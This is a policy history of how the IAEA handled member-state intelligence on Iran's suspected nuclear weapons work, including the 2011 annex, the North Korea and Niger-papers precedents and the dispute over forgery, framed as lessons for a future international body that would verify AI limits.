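# How the IAEA used member-state intelligence on Iran's suspected nuclear weapons work, and what it means for an AI verification body

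## The Agency, its inspections and the dispute with Iran up to 2011

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. On 8 November 2011 it sent its member governments a report on Iran, with a long annex of information indicating that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. Much of this information came from governments the Agency did not name. Iran called the central documents forgeries. Four years of talks and inspections followed, and in December 2015 the Agency issued a final assessment that upheld some of the claims, softened others and left several unsettled.

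The episode is relevant to proposals for an international body that would check limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Such a body might well learn of hidden projects from governments with intelligence services before its own inspectors found them. It would then have to decide what to do with information that it could neither fully check nor publish.

### Declared and undeclared material

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the Agency. Iran's took effect on 15 May 1974. Such an agreement covers all the uranium, plutonium and similar material in peaceful nuclear activities on a country's territory or under its control elsewhere. The government must declare that material and the plants that hold it, keep accounts of it, and let the Agency check them.

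Inspectors' everyday work resembles a financial audit. They compare a plant's books with the reports that the government sends to Vienna, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits. Routine inspections, the most common kind, cover only the points in a plant where inspectors expect nuclear material to pass, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. If a government's information is inadequate, the Agency may ask for a special inspection.

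The audit can be very detailed, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), the report that contains the annex, shows. Iran then had 15 declared nuclear facilities. The largest was the plant at Natanz for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors need a share of only a few per cent, while weapons need far more. Iran estimated that Natanz had produced 4,922 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment machines process, and inspectors had already verified the first 3,135. At a research laboratory, they measured 19.8 kilograms less natural uranium than the 270.7 kilograms the operator had declared. The Agency re-examined those figures in 2014 and concluded that the gap was within its measurement uncertainty, according to the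 IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015).

An audit of this kind tests whether a government's declarations are correct but cannot show that they are complete. For two decades the Agency in practice concentrated on declared material, plant by plant, and so missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until 1991. Since 1992 its governing board has repeatedly confirmed that the agreements also require the Agency to look for undeclared nuclear activities.

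That gave the Agency a clear duty but few powers to carry it out. The Additional Protocol, a separate legal document whose model text dates from 1997, adds more. A country that adopts it must give information about every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and admit inspectors to all of it. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting there, and can take swabs and other samples at places the government never declared. The country must also report its fuel-cycle research and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Hiroshima for Peace explains that when both instruments are in force, the Agency can reach a "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

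Countries choose whether to accept the Protocol. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had the Protocol. Iran signed a Protocol on 18 December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006, but never ratified it. In 2011 the Agency could verify that Iran had not diverted declared material. Because Iran was no longer applying the Protocol, the Agency could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material. Iran's defenders and critics could each quote the finding that supported them.

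### Weapons work without nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country needs large plants to make either, so guarding the material is a sensible way to guard against the bomb. But much of the remaining work requires neither material. Engineers can run calculations on ordinary computers, test explosives with a harmless metal in place of uranium, and redesign the nose of a missile, all without using any material their government would have to declare.

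Swabbing, one of the inspectors' best techniques, also fails to detect such work. Swabs from Iranian sites that had made, used or stored enrichment machinery picked up particles of enriched uranium, and the Agency spent years tracing where they came from. An office full of computers, or a test range used only for conventional explosives, would hold no such particles. The equipment is weak evidence too, since high-speed cameras and radiation detectors, both listed in the annex among Iran's suspicious purchases, have many civilian uses.

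The Agency's legal powers also depend on a link to nuclear material. The Agency conceded in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) that "absent some nexus to nuclear material" it had only limited authority to investigate possible weapons work. It kept asking for access as a matter of transparency, in effect as a courtesy, and Iran admitted inspectors to three defence-related sites on that basis. In 2008 the Agency's head told its board that inspectors had not detected any use of nuclear material in the alleged weapons studies. So even if the allegations were true, Iran could have done much of the work without using anything it had to declare.

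The United Nations Security Council closed much of this legal gap in June 2010. Resolution 1929 reaffirmed that Iran must cooperate fully on "possible military dimensions", the Agency's phrase for suspected weapons-related work, and must give the Agency prompt access to any site, equipment, person or document it requested. However, the resolution gave the inspectors no way to make Iran comply if it refused.

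### Who decides what

The Agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, carry out inspections, analyse the results and receive any intelligence governments choose to share. The Director General leads the Secretariat, and a deputy is in charge of safeguards. The Secretariat reports what it has found and what it could not find out, but it cannot punish anyone.

The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, judges whether a country has complied with its safeguards agreement. It receives the Director General's reports, tells a country what to do through resolutions, and can find the country in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. These are political decisions, and a government that has given the Secretariat intelligence may also vote on them.

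The Security Council can make demands that bind all UN members. It adopted six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, turning what had begun as appeals for transparency into legal obligations. In resolution 1929, it affirmed that the steps the Board had required of Iran were binding.

Two Directors General handled the Iranian case. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer and diplomat, held the post from 1997 to 2009. His reports of 2006 and 2007 contained a few paragraphs on the weapons allegations among many pages on enrichment. Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, succeeded him in December 2009 and was in office for both the annex and the final assessment. Amano chose to publish the case at length. He told the Board in September 2011 that he hoped to set out the basis for the Agency's concerns in greater detail so that all Member States (the governments that belong to the Agency) would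 be fully informed.

### From Natanz to the annex

The dispute began in August 2002, when news media reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Heavy water is used in a type of reactor that can run on natural uranium. At the Agency's annual conference, ElBaradei asked Iran's Vice President about both sites. He planned to visit them that October but, according to the IAEA (2003), did not get to Iran until 21 February 2003.

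That June he reported to the Board that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. According to the excerpts in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports*, Iran had not properly reported nuclear material, what it had done with the material, or the facilities that held it. In October 2003 Iran promised full disclosure. Over the following year inspectors confirmed that it had experimented with undeclared material at undeclared places, in some cases as far back as the late 1970s, and that the experiments included separating plutonium. Iran also admitted to contacts with the clandestine supply network built by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. The papers it had received from the network included a 15-page document on making uranium metal parts of a kind used in weapons. Iran maintained that it had never asked for the document.

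Specific allegations of nuclear weapons work emerged in 2005, when the Agency learned of over a thousand pages of documents supplied by a Member State. The documents, which the Agency came to call the "alleged studies documentation", described Iranian projects on uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile warhead. Iran called the allegations baseless.

On 24 September of that year the Board found Iran in non-compliance by a vote of 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, according to Kerr's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. The IAEA resolution bases the finding on the reporting failures that ElBaradei had detailed in November 2003, before the Agency knew of the documents. The finding therefore did not depend on the disputed intelligence about the alleged studies.

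In January 2006 Iran resumed enrichment research that it had suspended. The Board responded on 4 February by sending the case to the Security Council, and ElBaradei forwarded three years of reports and resolutions the same day. His cover letter appears in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2006). The Agency now had the Council's backing, but two days after the vote Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the Agency lost much of its access.

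On 21 August 2007, Iran and the Secretariat agreed a work plan that seemed to offer a way to resolve the dispute. ElBaradei attached it to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2007). They would take six open questions about Iran's past nuclear activities largely in sequence, from its plutonium experiments to a uranium mine. By February 2008 the Agency regarded all six as settled. The plan set looser terms for the alleged studies. The Agency would show Iran the documents, and Iran, "as a sign of good will", would review them and send its assessment. Iran replied in May 2008 with a 117-page document that confirmed some names and places but dismissed the allegations as forgery.

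According to the Agency, Iran stopped engaging with it substantively on the matter that August. The two sides also disagreed about whether they had completed the work plan, which provided for a return to routine inspections on completion. In May 2011 Fereydoun Abbasi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, offered to receive further questions once the Agency declared the plan fully implemented. Amano refused because of the concerns about possible military dimensions. Iran was treating its written reply as the end of a procedure, while the Secretariat had expected it to start a discussion.

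Meanwhile, other events were eroding trust. Iran had agreed in 2003 to report any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one, but stopped honouring that commitment in March 2007. In September 2009 it told the Agency of an enrichment plant under construction at Fordow, near Qom. The Agency noted that Iran had declared this plant, like those at Natanz, only after the Agency had heard of it from others. Member States kept sending the Agency information on suspected weapons work. The Secretariat wrote to Iran about this information in October 2010. In November 2011 it published the annex, judging the information in it to be "overall, credible".

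Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced nothing. A new framework for cooperation in November 2013 was more productive. On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and six world powers concluded their nuclear deal, Iran and the Agency signed a Road-map for clarifying the questions in the annex by the end of the year. In its final assessment, on 2 December, the Agency concluded that Iran had pursued weapons-related work as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some activities afterwards. It found no credible sign of any such activities after 2009.

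The wider dispute over Iran's nuclear programme continued into 2026. On 10 June, a year after Israeli and US attacks on Iran's enrichment plants, the Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026).

### The twelve areas of the annex

The Secretariat sorted its evidence under twelve headings in 2011, which it reused in 2015. Only the heading on acquiring nuclear material mainly concerns something inspectors can weigh and count. For the other eleven, the Secretariat relied on documents, satellite images, interviews and what Member States told it.

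1. Programme management structure: whether one organisation, with ties to the Ministry of Defence, ran the work.
2. Procurement activities: attempts to buy useful equipment, some of them through companies that hid the real customer.
3. Nuclear material acquisition: a possible source of uranium outside the declared programme.
4. Nuclear components for an explosive device: preparations for making a weapon's uranium metal parts.
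5. Detonator development: fast, precisely timed detonators.
6. Initiation of high explosives: a system for setting off an explosive charge at many points at once.
7. Hydrodynamic experiments: explosive tests of a design, with other materials in place of nuclear ones.
8. Modelling and calculations: computer studies of how a nuclear device would behave.
9. Neutron initiator: a component that starts the chain reaction.
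10. Conducting a test: preparations that would be useful for a nuclear test explosion.
11. Integration into a missile delivery vehicle: engineering studies for fitting a new payload into Iran's Shahab 3 missile.
12. Fuzing, arming and firing system: the mechanism that keeps the payload safe in flight and sets it off at the target.

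## Earlier uses of national intelligence: North Korea in 1993 and Iraq in 2003

The Agency had received intelligence about suspected weapons programmes before the documents on Iran reached it in 2005. In North Korea, US satellite images had shown inspectors where they might find evidence of undeclared plutonium. On Iraq, several governments had given the Agency papers about a uranium purchase, and its staff found that the papers were fake.

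### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. The declaration it submitted that May listed a nearly complete reprocessing plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory at Yongbyon. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea stated that it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, and had recovered a small quantity of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

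Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the radioactive waste that reprocessing leaves behind. Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor as Director General, described the results in a briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). The mix of isotopes in the waste should have matched the plutonium but did not. Blix compared the two to "two gloves which don't match". The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, although North Korea admitted to only one. Blix could not say whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

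North Korea had voluntarily let inspectors take swabs at the plant. Its officials did not realise how much laboratories could learn from the swabs, according to former Agency staff in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from a US government laboratory.

The samples showed that something was missing but not where it was. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but by Blix's figures, separating one kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide. The United States supplied satellite images of two places at Yongbyon, though Blix publicly called the source only "a third party". 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) identifies the places as Building 500, next to the Radiochemical Laboratory, and the "Old Waste Site".

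Two Agency officials had visited the building in September 1992. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment inside. Satellite images taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping later hid. Its layout suggested a waste store. Images of the other site from that autumn showed North Korea covering it with earth, erasing the road to it and planting trees and shrubs. Inspectors could interpret the images because the layout closely resembled that of a waste site they already knew at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad.

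Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first the Agency had sought at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both places were military and unrelated to nuclear work. Later that month the Board met in closed session, where the Secretariat's experts explained the mismatched samples and showed the images, including some of the waste site before and after North Korea buried it. A former official recalls in the PNNL series that the Board had never been given such a presentation about one country.

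On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, and no member insisted on a vote. North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

The images carried weight because they helped answer a question the Agency's own measurements had already raised. Even a government that distrusted American intelligence still had to explain the sample results. If the images were misleading, an inspection could have shown it, but North Korea never allowed one. By the end of 2002 it had also disabled the Agency's monitoring equipment at declared plants, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002).

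### The Niger papers

The Iraqi case began with an allegation that no measurement supported. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in late November 2002, after four years away, to find out whether it had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American and British officials were saying that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The official who examined the evidence for this recalls, in another of the PNNL conversations, that the Agency needed a few months to obtain it. The evidence consisted of about a dozen pages of letters and similar papers, which pointed to an agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001.

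The United States gave the papers to the IAEA in February 2003. It had received them from another government and, according to the CIA's *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), told the IAEA that it had doubts about them.

Agency staff put the allegation to Iraq and Niger, and both denied any deal. The denials proved little, since either government would have had reason to lie. Iraq also suggested that the story came from an official's innocent tour of several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999. Staff settled the question by comparing the form, format, contents and signatures of the suspect papers with those of genuine letters from various parts of Niger's government. They concluded that the papers were fakes, and outside experts agreed. The errors cannot have been subtle, because the official who examined the papers says he needed only a couple of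 hours to see that they were wrong. The method depended on having authentic letters, which Niger could supply but a government hiding a weapons project would not.

ElBaradei reported the result to the Security Council on 7 March 2003 in an IAEA statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. He called the documents "not authentic" and the specific allegations "unfounded", but promised to follow up any further evidence. He also addressed the suspicion that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iraq had supplied design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and inspectors concluded from these and from interviews that the tubes were probably for rockets. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Four days later, the CIA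 wrote that it did not dispute his finding on the Niger documents. The US-led invasion began on 20 March.

The official who examined the papers was most troubled that many people in national governments had handled them and nobody had stopped them. He suspected that analysts had shaped their work to please superiors who wanted proof against Iraq. He attributes the Agency's better judgement to its years of inspections there, which let staff tell new claims from repeated ones. Staff could also follow up bad tips without much political damage, because they had the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a special inspection that found nothing would be much more damaging politically.

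The Agency had shown that it could catch a forgery. But another participant in the PNNL conversation complains that the affair made governments suspicious again of the Agency using intelligence at all. Critics of the Iranian documents also later compared them with the Niger papers.

### The legal basis for using intelligence

The Agency's founding Statute does not mention intelligence. Under Article VIII, each member "should" make available whatever information it judges helpful to the Agency. A government may therefore pass on intelligence, and it alone decides what to share. The drafters seem to have been thinking of scientific data, since the same article requires the Agency to make the information available "in an accessible form". Few intelligence services would share anything on those terms. Article VII offers these services some protection by forbidding Agency staff to disclose confidential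 information. It also forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

The Agency's duty to look for undeclared material is a firmer basis, because it can hardly do so without information about where to look. Laura Rockwood, a former Agency lawyer, traces that duty in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which governments negotiated in 1970 and 1971, gives the Agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. One government proposed that inspections concern "solely" the material a country had reported, but the drafters rejected this.

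After Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, the Board applied this reading in several cases. That September it asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's declared inventory was complete as well as correct. An IAEA report from 1992 records that in February of that year the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to carry out special inspections and to obtain additional information and access to additional locations, though it expected such inspections to be rare. A year later the Board backed Blix's request to North Korea.

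A few governments have objected that these decisions concerned particular countries, or that some were only summaries by the Board's chairman. Rockwood replies that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance. She adds that the Board had used chairman's summaries for matters as serious as the non-compliance of Iraq and Romania.

### Weapons work without nuclear material

The day after the annex on Iran appeared, Joyner (2011), a law professor at the University of Alabama, argued in *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA* that the Agency had no right to produce it. His argument starts from Iran's safeguards agreement, which applies safeguards to fissionable material for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that Iran does not divert it to weapons. Detonator tests and computer models need no such material, so in his view the Agency could neither investigate them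 nor report on them. He thinks Amano expressed only "concern" because there was no rule against which to measure Iran's conduct.

Joyner also denies that such work would have broken the NPT itself. The treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons to "manufacture" them. A Soviet draft of 1965 would also have forbidden them to "prepare for the manufacture", but the final text does not. He concludes that a country may study warheads as long as it does not build one, or perhaps its components. William Foster, who led the US delegation in the treaty negotiations, took a broader view. He told senators in 1968 that evidence that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show non-compliance. Joyner answers that nobody can reliably prove what a government intends to do later. He adds that Japan and Germany also know how to build a bomb and are not criticised for it. That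 comparison is weaker than the rest of his argument, because the annex alleged an organised project to design a warhead, not just general technical ability.

In a debate with the former US official Christopher Ford, Joyner went further and called it "irrelevant" whether Iran had undeclared material, as long as it had not diverted its declared material. Ford replied that "all" material includes undeclared material (Joyner and Ford, *IAEA Legal Standards*), and the drafting history supports him.

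Joyner has a better case on weapons work that has no known link to nuclear material. The Agency conceded in 2006 that its authority was limited without such a link. Joyner's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (Arms Control Law, 2013) quotes a 1995 Board statement that describes the purpose of comprehensive agreements entirely in terms of material. The best answer to him is that weapons work can be a lead to undeclared material, because a government designing a warhead will need uranium or plutonium for it and may already have some it has not declared. This justifies asking questions and informing the Board, but it does not by itself oblige a country to open a conventional explosives range.

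Resolution 1929 had already placed that obligation on Iran. Joyner denies that one international organisation can enlarge another's authority "by fiat", but the resolution bound Iran directly, whether or not it enlarged the Agency's powers. Iran shared Joyner's view of the mandate and also objected to the source of the allegations. In a later dispute over access, according to Russia in Global Affairs, Iran maintained that papers based on "fabricated" intelligence did not entitle the Agency to make any requests.

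### Russia and the State-level concept

From 2012 Russia led a challenge to the Agency's use of information from other governments. The dispute arose over the "State-level concept", the Secretariat's name for planning inspections around a country as a whole instead of applying the same criteria to every plant of a given type. This gives the Secretariat more discretion, and it may consider what other governments have told it about the country. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), Russia in particular questioned at Board meetings whether such information would bias safeguards. Rockwood, in her Arms Control Association article, found the challenge surprising. Russia had supported the early reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement of its own.

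Russia's representative to the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov, made the case in detail at a symposium in Vienna in October 2014 (*Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, 2014). He accepted that the Secretariat may use all relevant information available to it, but said this was not a "blank check". He argued that interested parties make false allegations and that nothing guaranteed the Secretariat would recognise them. Intelligence services, he said, might also use inspectors to test their own information, treating the Agency's safeguards department as one of their branches. He wanted the Secretariat to use outside information only if the supplier had provided it officially and openly. He also wanted it to disclose the source and defend the information in open discussion at the Board, with the accused country able to answer in public.

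The Secretariat had set out its position two months earlier in GOV/2014/41, the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It pointed out that the Board had known since 1991 that the Secretariat used information governments had collected "through national means", a common euphemism for intelligence. Such information was a very small part of the total, which included some 700,000 entries a year from countries' own nuclear accounts. Staff assessed each item's accuracy and compared it with everything else they knew about the country, and any follow-up began with questions to that country. Committees within the safeguards department then reviewed the evaluation. The Secretariat acknowledged that some third-party information had lacked credibility, while other items had proved accurate. In a footnote on the dispute over the mandate,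 it said it would follow up any credible indications of weapons-related activities and inform the Board.

Much of this does not address Berdennikov's objection. A few satellite images can help bring a country before the Security Council, even if intelligence is a small share of the total information. The checks also take place inside the Secretariat, so the Board and the accused country still have to trust its judgement. But if governments had to identify themselves and defend their information openly, as Berdennikov proposed, they would probably share much less of it, and the Agency cannot compel them to share any. Blix had found a compromise in 1993, when the Board examined the images behind closed doors and he did not name the supplier in public. This was possible only because the United States was willing to let other governments see its satellite images.

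The General Conference, the annual meeting of all Member States, adopted a resolution on the State-level concept by consensus in September 2014. But in a later statement, Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations said it still had "serious concerns" about the reform and was waiting for a comprehensive report on it.

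## The alleged studies documents and Iran's charge of forgery

The alleged studies documentation gave the Agency most of its detail about the AMAD Plan, the organised weapons project that Iran reportedly halted in late 2003. According to the annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), the documentation included letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings. Iran has always called it a forgery. The Agency thought forgery unlikely, but it had received much of the material only as electronic files and had few ways to test them.

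### How the documents reached the Agency

The Agency did not publicly name the Member State that had supplied the documents. In June 2008, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the Board that the United States had supplied all but one of them, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations* (2008).

American officials had given journalists a similar account. The New York Times reported in November 2005 that US intelligence officials had met the Agency's leaders in Vienna that July and shown them the contents of what they said was a stolen Iranian laptop. Gareth Porter, an American journalist who became the best-known critic of the documents, gave a different account in his book Manufactured Crisis (2014). He wrote that a former German foreign ministry official, Karsten Voigt, had traced the papers to a member of the Mujahedin-e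 Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group. By this account, German intelligence officers had doubts about the man.

Nobody can check either story from public records. The difference matters because an exile group that wanted to bring down the Iranian government had a motive to invent evidence against it. A computer stolen from an engineer would be a better source, although someone could still have added files to it later. According to the annex, the Agency met its supplier several times and asked for more information on the underlying sources. The Agency did not publish what it learned.

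In its September 2008 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA wrote that the documents it had presented to Iran appeared to come from "multiple sources over different periods of time", which does not fit a single laptop very well. If Soltanieh was right, one of the documents came from a government other than the United States. But "appeared" was cautious, and several sources can turn out to be several people passing on the same files.

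### What the documents described

ElBaradei attached a list of 18 items to his report of 26 May 2008, which the UN Security Council (2008) also circulated. The list is still the best public guide to what the Agency showed Iran. It has three headings, one for each alleged project.

The first heading, the green salt project, covered a flowsheet for a chemical process and a business letter with handwritten notes. The second, high explosives testing, covered an 11-page report in Farsi on detonator tests, a sketch of an underground test arrangement with a shaft 400 metres deep, and a five-page document in English about setting off an explosive charge at many points at once. Most of the technical reports came under the third heading, the missile re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries the payload back through the atmosphere. These reports dealt with fitting a new payload into the Shahab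 3 missile and with the system that would make the payload explode. The documents also included letters that a project leader in the Defence Ministry had supposedly exchanged with the heads of individual projects.

None of this was a design for the nuclear core of a bomb. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, told the Board that the Agency had no information on Iran designing or making a weapon's nuclear parts, apart from the uranium metal document from the Khan network. The case depended on links between the items. A detonator, a deep shaft and a redesigned missile nose each have other possible uses, and they point to a nuclear weapon much more clearly if they belong to one project. The documents that would show those links were therefore especially important, and they were also the hardest for Iran to see.

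### Access without copies

The work plan of August 2007 was ambiguous about what Iran would get. The Agency promised Iran "access to the documentation it has in its possession" on the three projects (IAEA, 2007). Under the next sentence, Iran would review the documents and send its assessment "upon receiving all related documents". "Access" could mean only viewing the documents on a screen, but "receiving" suggests that Iran would get copies to keep. The promise also covered only documents the Agency possessed, and the states supplying the intelligence had shown it some papers without handing them over.

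The Agency showed Iran the material between February and May 2008. By Soltanieh's account, Iranian experts saw 86 pages as a slide presentation, took notes and went through them in three days. Iran asked for copies before the next round of talks. The Agency gave Iran a list of the documents but said the United States had not permitted it to hand over the documents themselves. Soltanieh asked the Board whether a government that supplies allegations may also instruct the Secretariat how and when to use them. He suggested that this violated the Statute's ban on instructions from governments.

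On 2 June 2008, ElBaradei confirmed to the Board that the Agency had received much of the information only in electronic form and "was unfortunately not authorized to provide copies to Iran". He asked for the release of documents that would not help anyone build a weapon, and specifically mentioned those "purportedly showing interconnections" between the three projects.

Iran had a strong complaint about these interconnections. Its explanatory note on the annex, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication du 8 décembre 2011 reçue de la mission permanente* (2012), quotes a written statement of 13 May 2008 in which the Agency acknowledged that it had neither given nor shown Iran any document establishing an administrative link between the green salt project and the other two. Iran argued that the file therefore had no internal coherence, and complained that the Director General's reports had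 never mentioned the statement. The annex does contain a similar admission. The Secretariat wrote that it could not demonstrate the connection to Iran in May 2008, but had since seen documents that established it.

The suppliers probably imposed their restrictions because some of the papers might have taught other countries something about weapons, and because exact copies could have helped Iran work out which office, computer or person had leaked them. These are serious reasons, but the restrictions gave Iran an argument that other governments found persuasive. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement's leadership in Vienna, supported Iran's position and criticised the governments that would not let the Agency share the documents, according to a leaked American report of a Board meeting, WikiLeaks' *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA293* (2009).

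The Secretariat had come to share some of this frustration. In the IAEA's report of 28 August 2009, the Secretariat conceded that it had "limited means to authenticate independently" the documentation behind the alleged studies. It added that some Member States' constraints on sharing information with Iran were making detailed discussions more difficult. In a more general public statement, the IAEA said it had "limited means to determine the veracity" of information from outside sources. ElBaradei, in *Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, counted the authenticity of the information among the most difficult and important questions still open, and wanted Iran to help answer it by giving the Agency access to people, information and places.

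In August 2008 the Agency asked Iran to go through the material and say which parts were correct and which were fabricated. Iran could have started on this from what it had already seen, without copies. The Agency also offered to work out a way for Iran to show that the work was not nuclear while protecting its conventional military secrets. Iran replied that it could not prove a forgery without the documents, and that some of the questions touched on sensitive missile work. By September Iran had not provided the information, documents, locations or people the Agency had asked for.

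### Iran's case

Iran's 117-page reply of May 2008 dealt mostly with the documents' form. According to Soltanieh's speech to the Board the following month, only a few of the pages that Iran saw were letters, and none of these followed the Defence Ministry's official format. The rest were pages with some typed sentences. None carried a classification mark, and nobody had produced originals. He said the only link to Iran was that some of the papers contained Persian words. According to the Agency's summary, Iran also argued that anyone could have manipulated electronic files and that such papers were easy to fabricate.

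In later notes, Iran also complained about the burden of proof. In its note on the annex, it asked how the Agency could endorse accusations without authenticated original documents and then require the accused country to prove its innocence. It recalled the Board's 1995 discussion of stronger safeguards, when, by Iran's account, some governments had wanted a presumption of innocence and an explicit ban on using intelligence. Those members raised these concerns in debate, but the Board did not adopt them as a rule.

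In the note, Iran also overstated the Agency's admission of August 2009 by presenting it as confirmation that the alleged studies were politically motivated and without foundation. Having few means to authenticate a document is a reason to doubt it, but doesn't show that it is false. Iran was still alleging forgery two years later. In the IAEA's *Communication Dated September 12 2013 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2013), it accused the Director General of relying on forged information from Western intelligence services "without any authenticity verification".

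Porter made the case in more detail, drawing on interviews with Soltanieh and an unnamed senior Agency official. His 2009 Common Dreams article, *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged*, reports that the letters lacked government seals as well as security markings. Soltanieh told Porter that he had pointed this out to Agency staff in Tehran in spring 2008 and many times at the Board, and that nobody had ever challenged him. Porter found no mention of it in the Agency's reports. The May 2008 report recorded only that Iran considered the documents incomplete and their structure inconsistent.

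The official agreed with Soltanieh that the marks were missing but said this was "not a killer argument", because the suppliers might have removed them. Porter objected that no intelligence agency would have a reason to remove marks that helped to prove a document genuine. But an agency might remove stamps, serial numbers and distribution lists because they can show which copy of a document has leaked. A forger capable of writing a long series of engineering reports would also probably have thought to stamp them "secret". The missing marks are therefore weak evidence either way. The official also did not know whether the original letters had been marked, which is more damaging because it suggests that by 2009 the Agency had not asked its suppliers this simple question.

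Porter contrasted this with the Niger papers, which Agency staff had exposed as forgeries by comparing them with genuine letters. Iran could have made a similar test possible by handing over authentic Defence Ministry letters from the same offices and years. But the Agency would still have had to trust Iran's choice of samples, and the suppliers of the files might have deleted the features it needed to check.

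In the article, the official recalled reading in the Washington Post that three laboratories had examined the documents and two had found them credible. The reporter, Dafna Linzer, told Porter that she had written no such thing. Her February 2006 article mentioned one laboratory, Sandia in New Mexico, which had run computer simulations of the missile work and concluded that none of the plans would have worked. When Porter asked whether the Agency had tried to obtain Sandia's results, the official would say only, "Our people follow up." If a senior official familiar with the investigation was relying on a half-remembered newspaper story, the Agency had probably not yet received much forensic evidence. Two years later, the annex records that the Agency had questioned its supplier about the supplier's own forensic work on the documents it had provided, but the Agency did not describe the results.

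### How well the Agency's answers hold up

The Secretariat defended the documents mainly by pointing to how extensive and interconnected they were. In the annex it judged that their quantity, scope and contents made forgery or fabrication "not likely". It found the engineering reports on the missile consistent with each other and with other information about the same project. Small details also recurred across the file. For example, the dimensions of the new missile payload matched those in the documents on explosives.

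This is a reasonable argument, because each additional technical report gives a forger another chance to contradict himself. It is weaker if the forger is a government that could assign a team of weapons engineers to the job. Consistency between documents also proves less if one supplier provided them all. Iran could not examine the basis for the argument. If Soltanieh's figure is right, it had seen 86 pages, less than a tenth of a file that the Agency put at over a thousand. Soltanieh also said that a senior safeguards official had assured Iran that it had seen everything, which may have meant everything the Agency was allowed to show.

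Its other answer was that Iran had confirmed some of the contents, including the names of people, places and organisations. A senior Agency official disagreed in a second article by Porter, for Common Dreams (2009), saying that anyone could easily obtain the names of people in Iran's military and civilian organisations. "It's not difficult to cook up such a document," he said. His point holds for well-known officials and large institutes, but much less for the minor details that an outsider would not think to look up, which were the ones worth checking.

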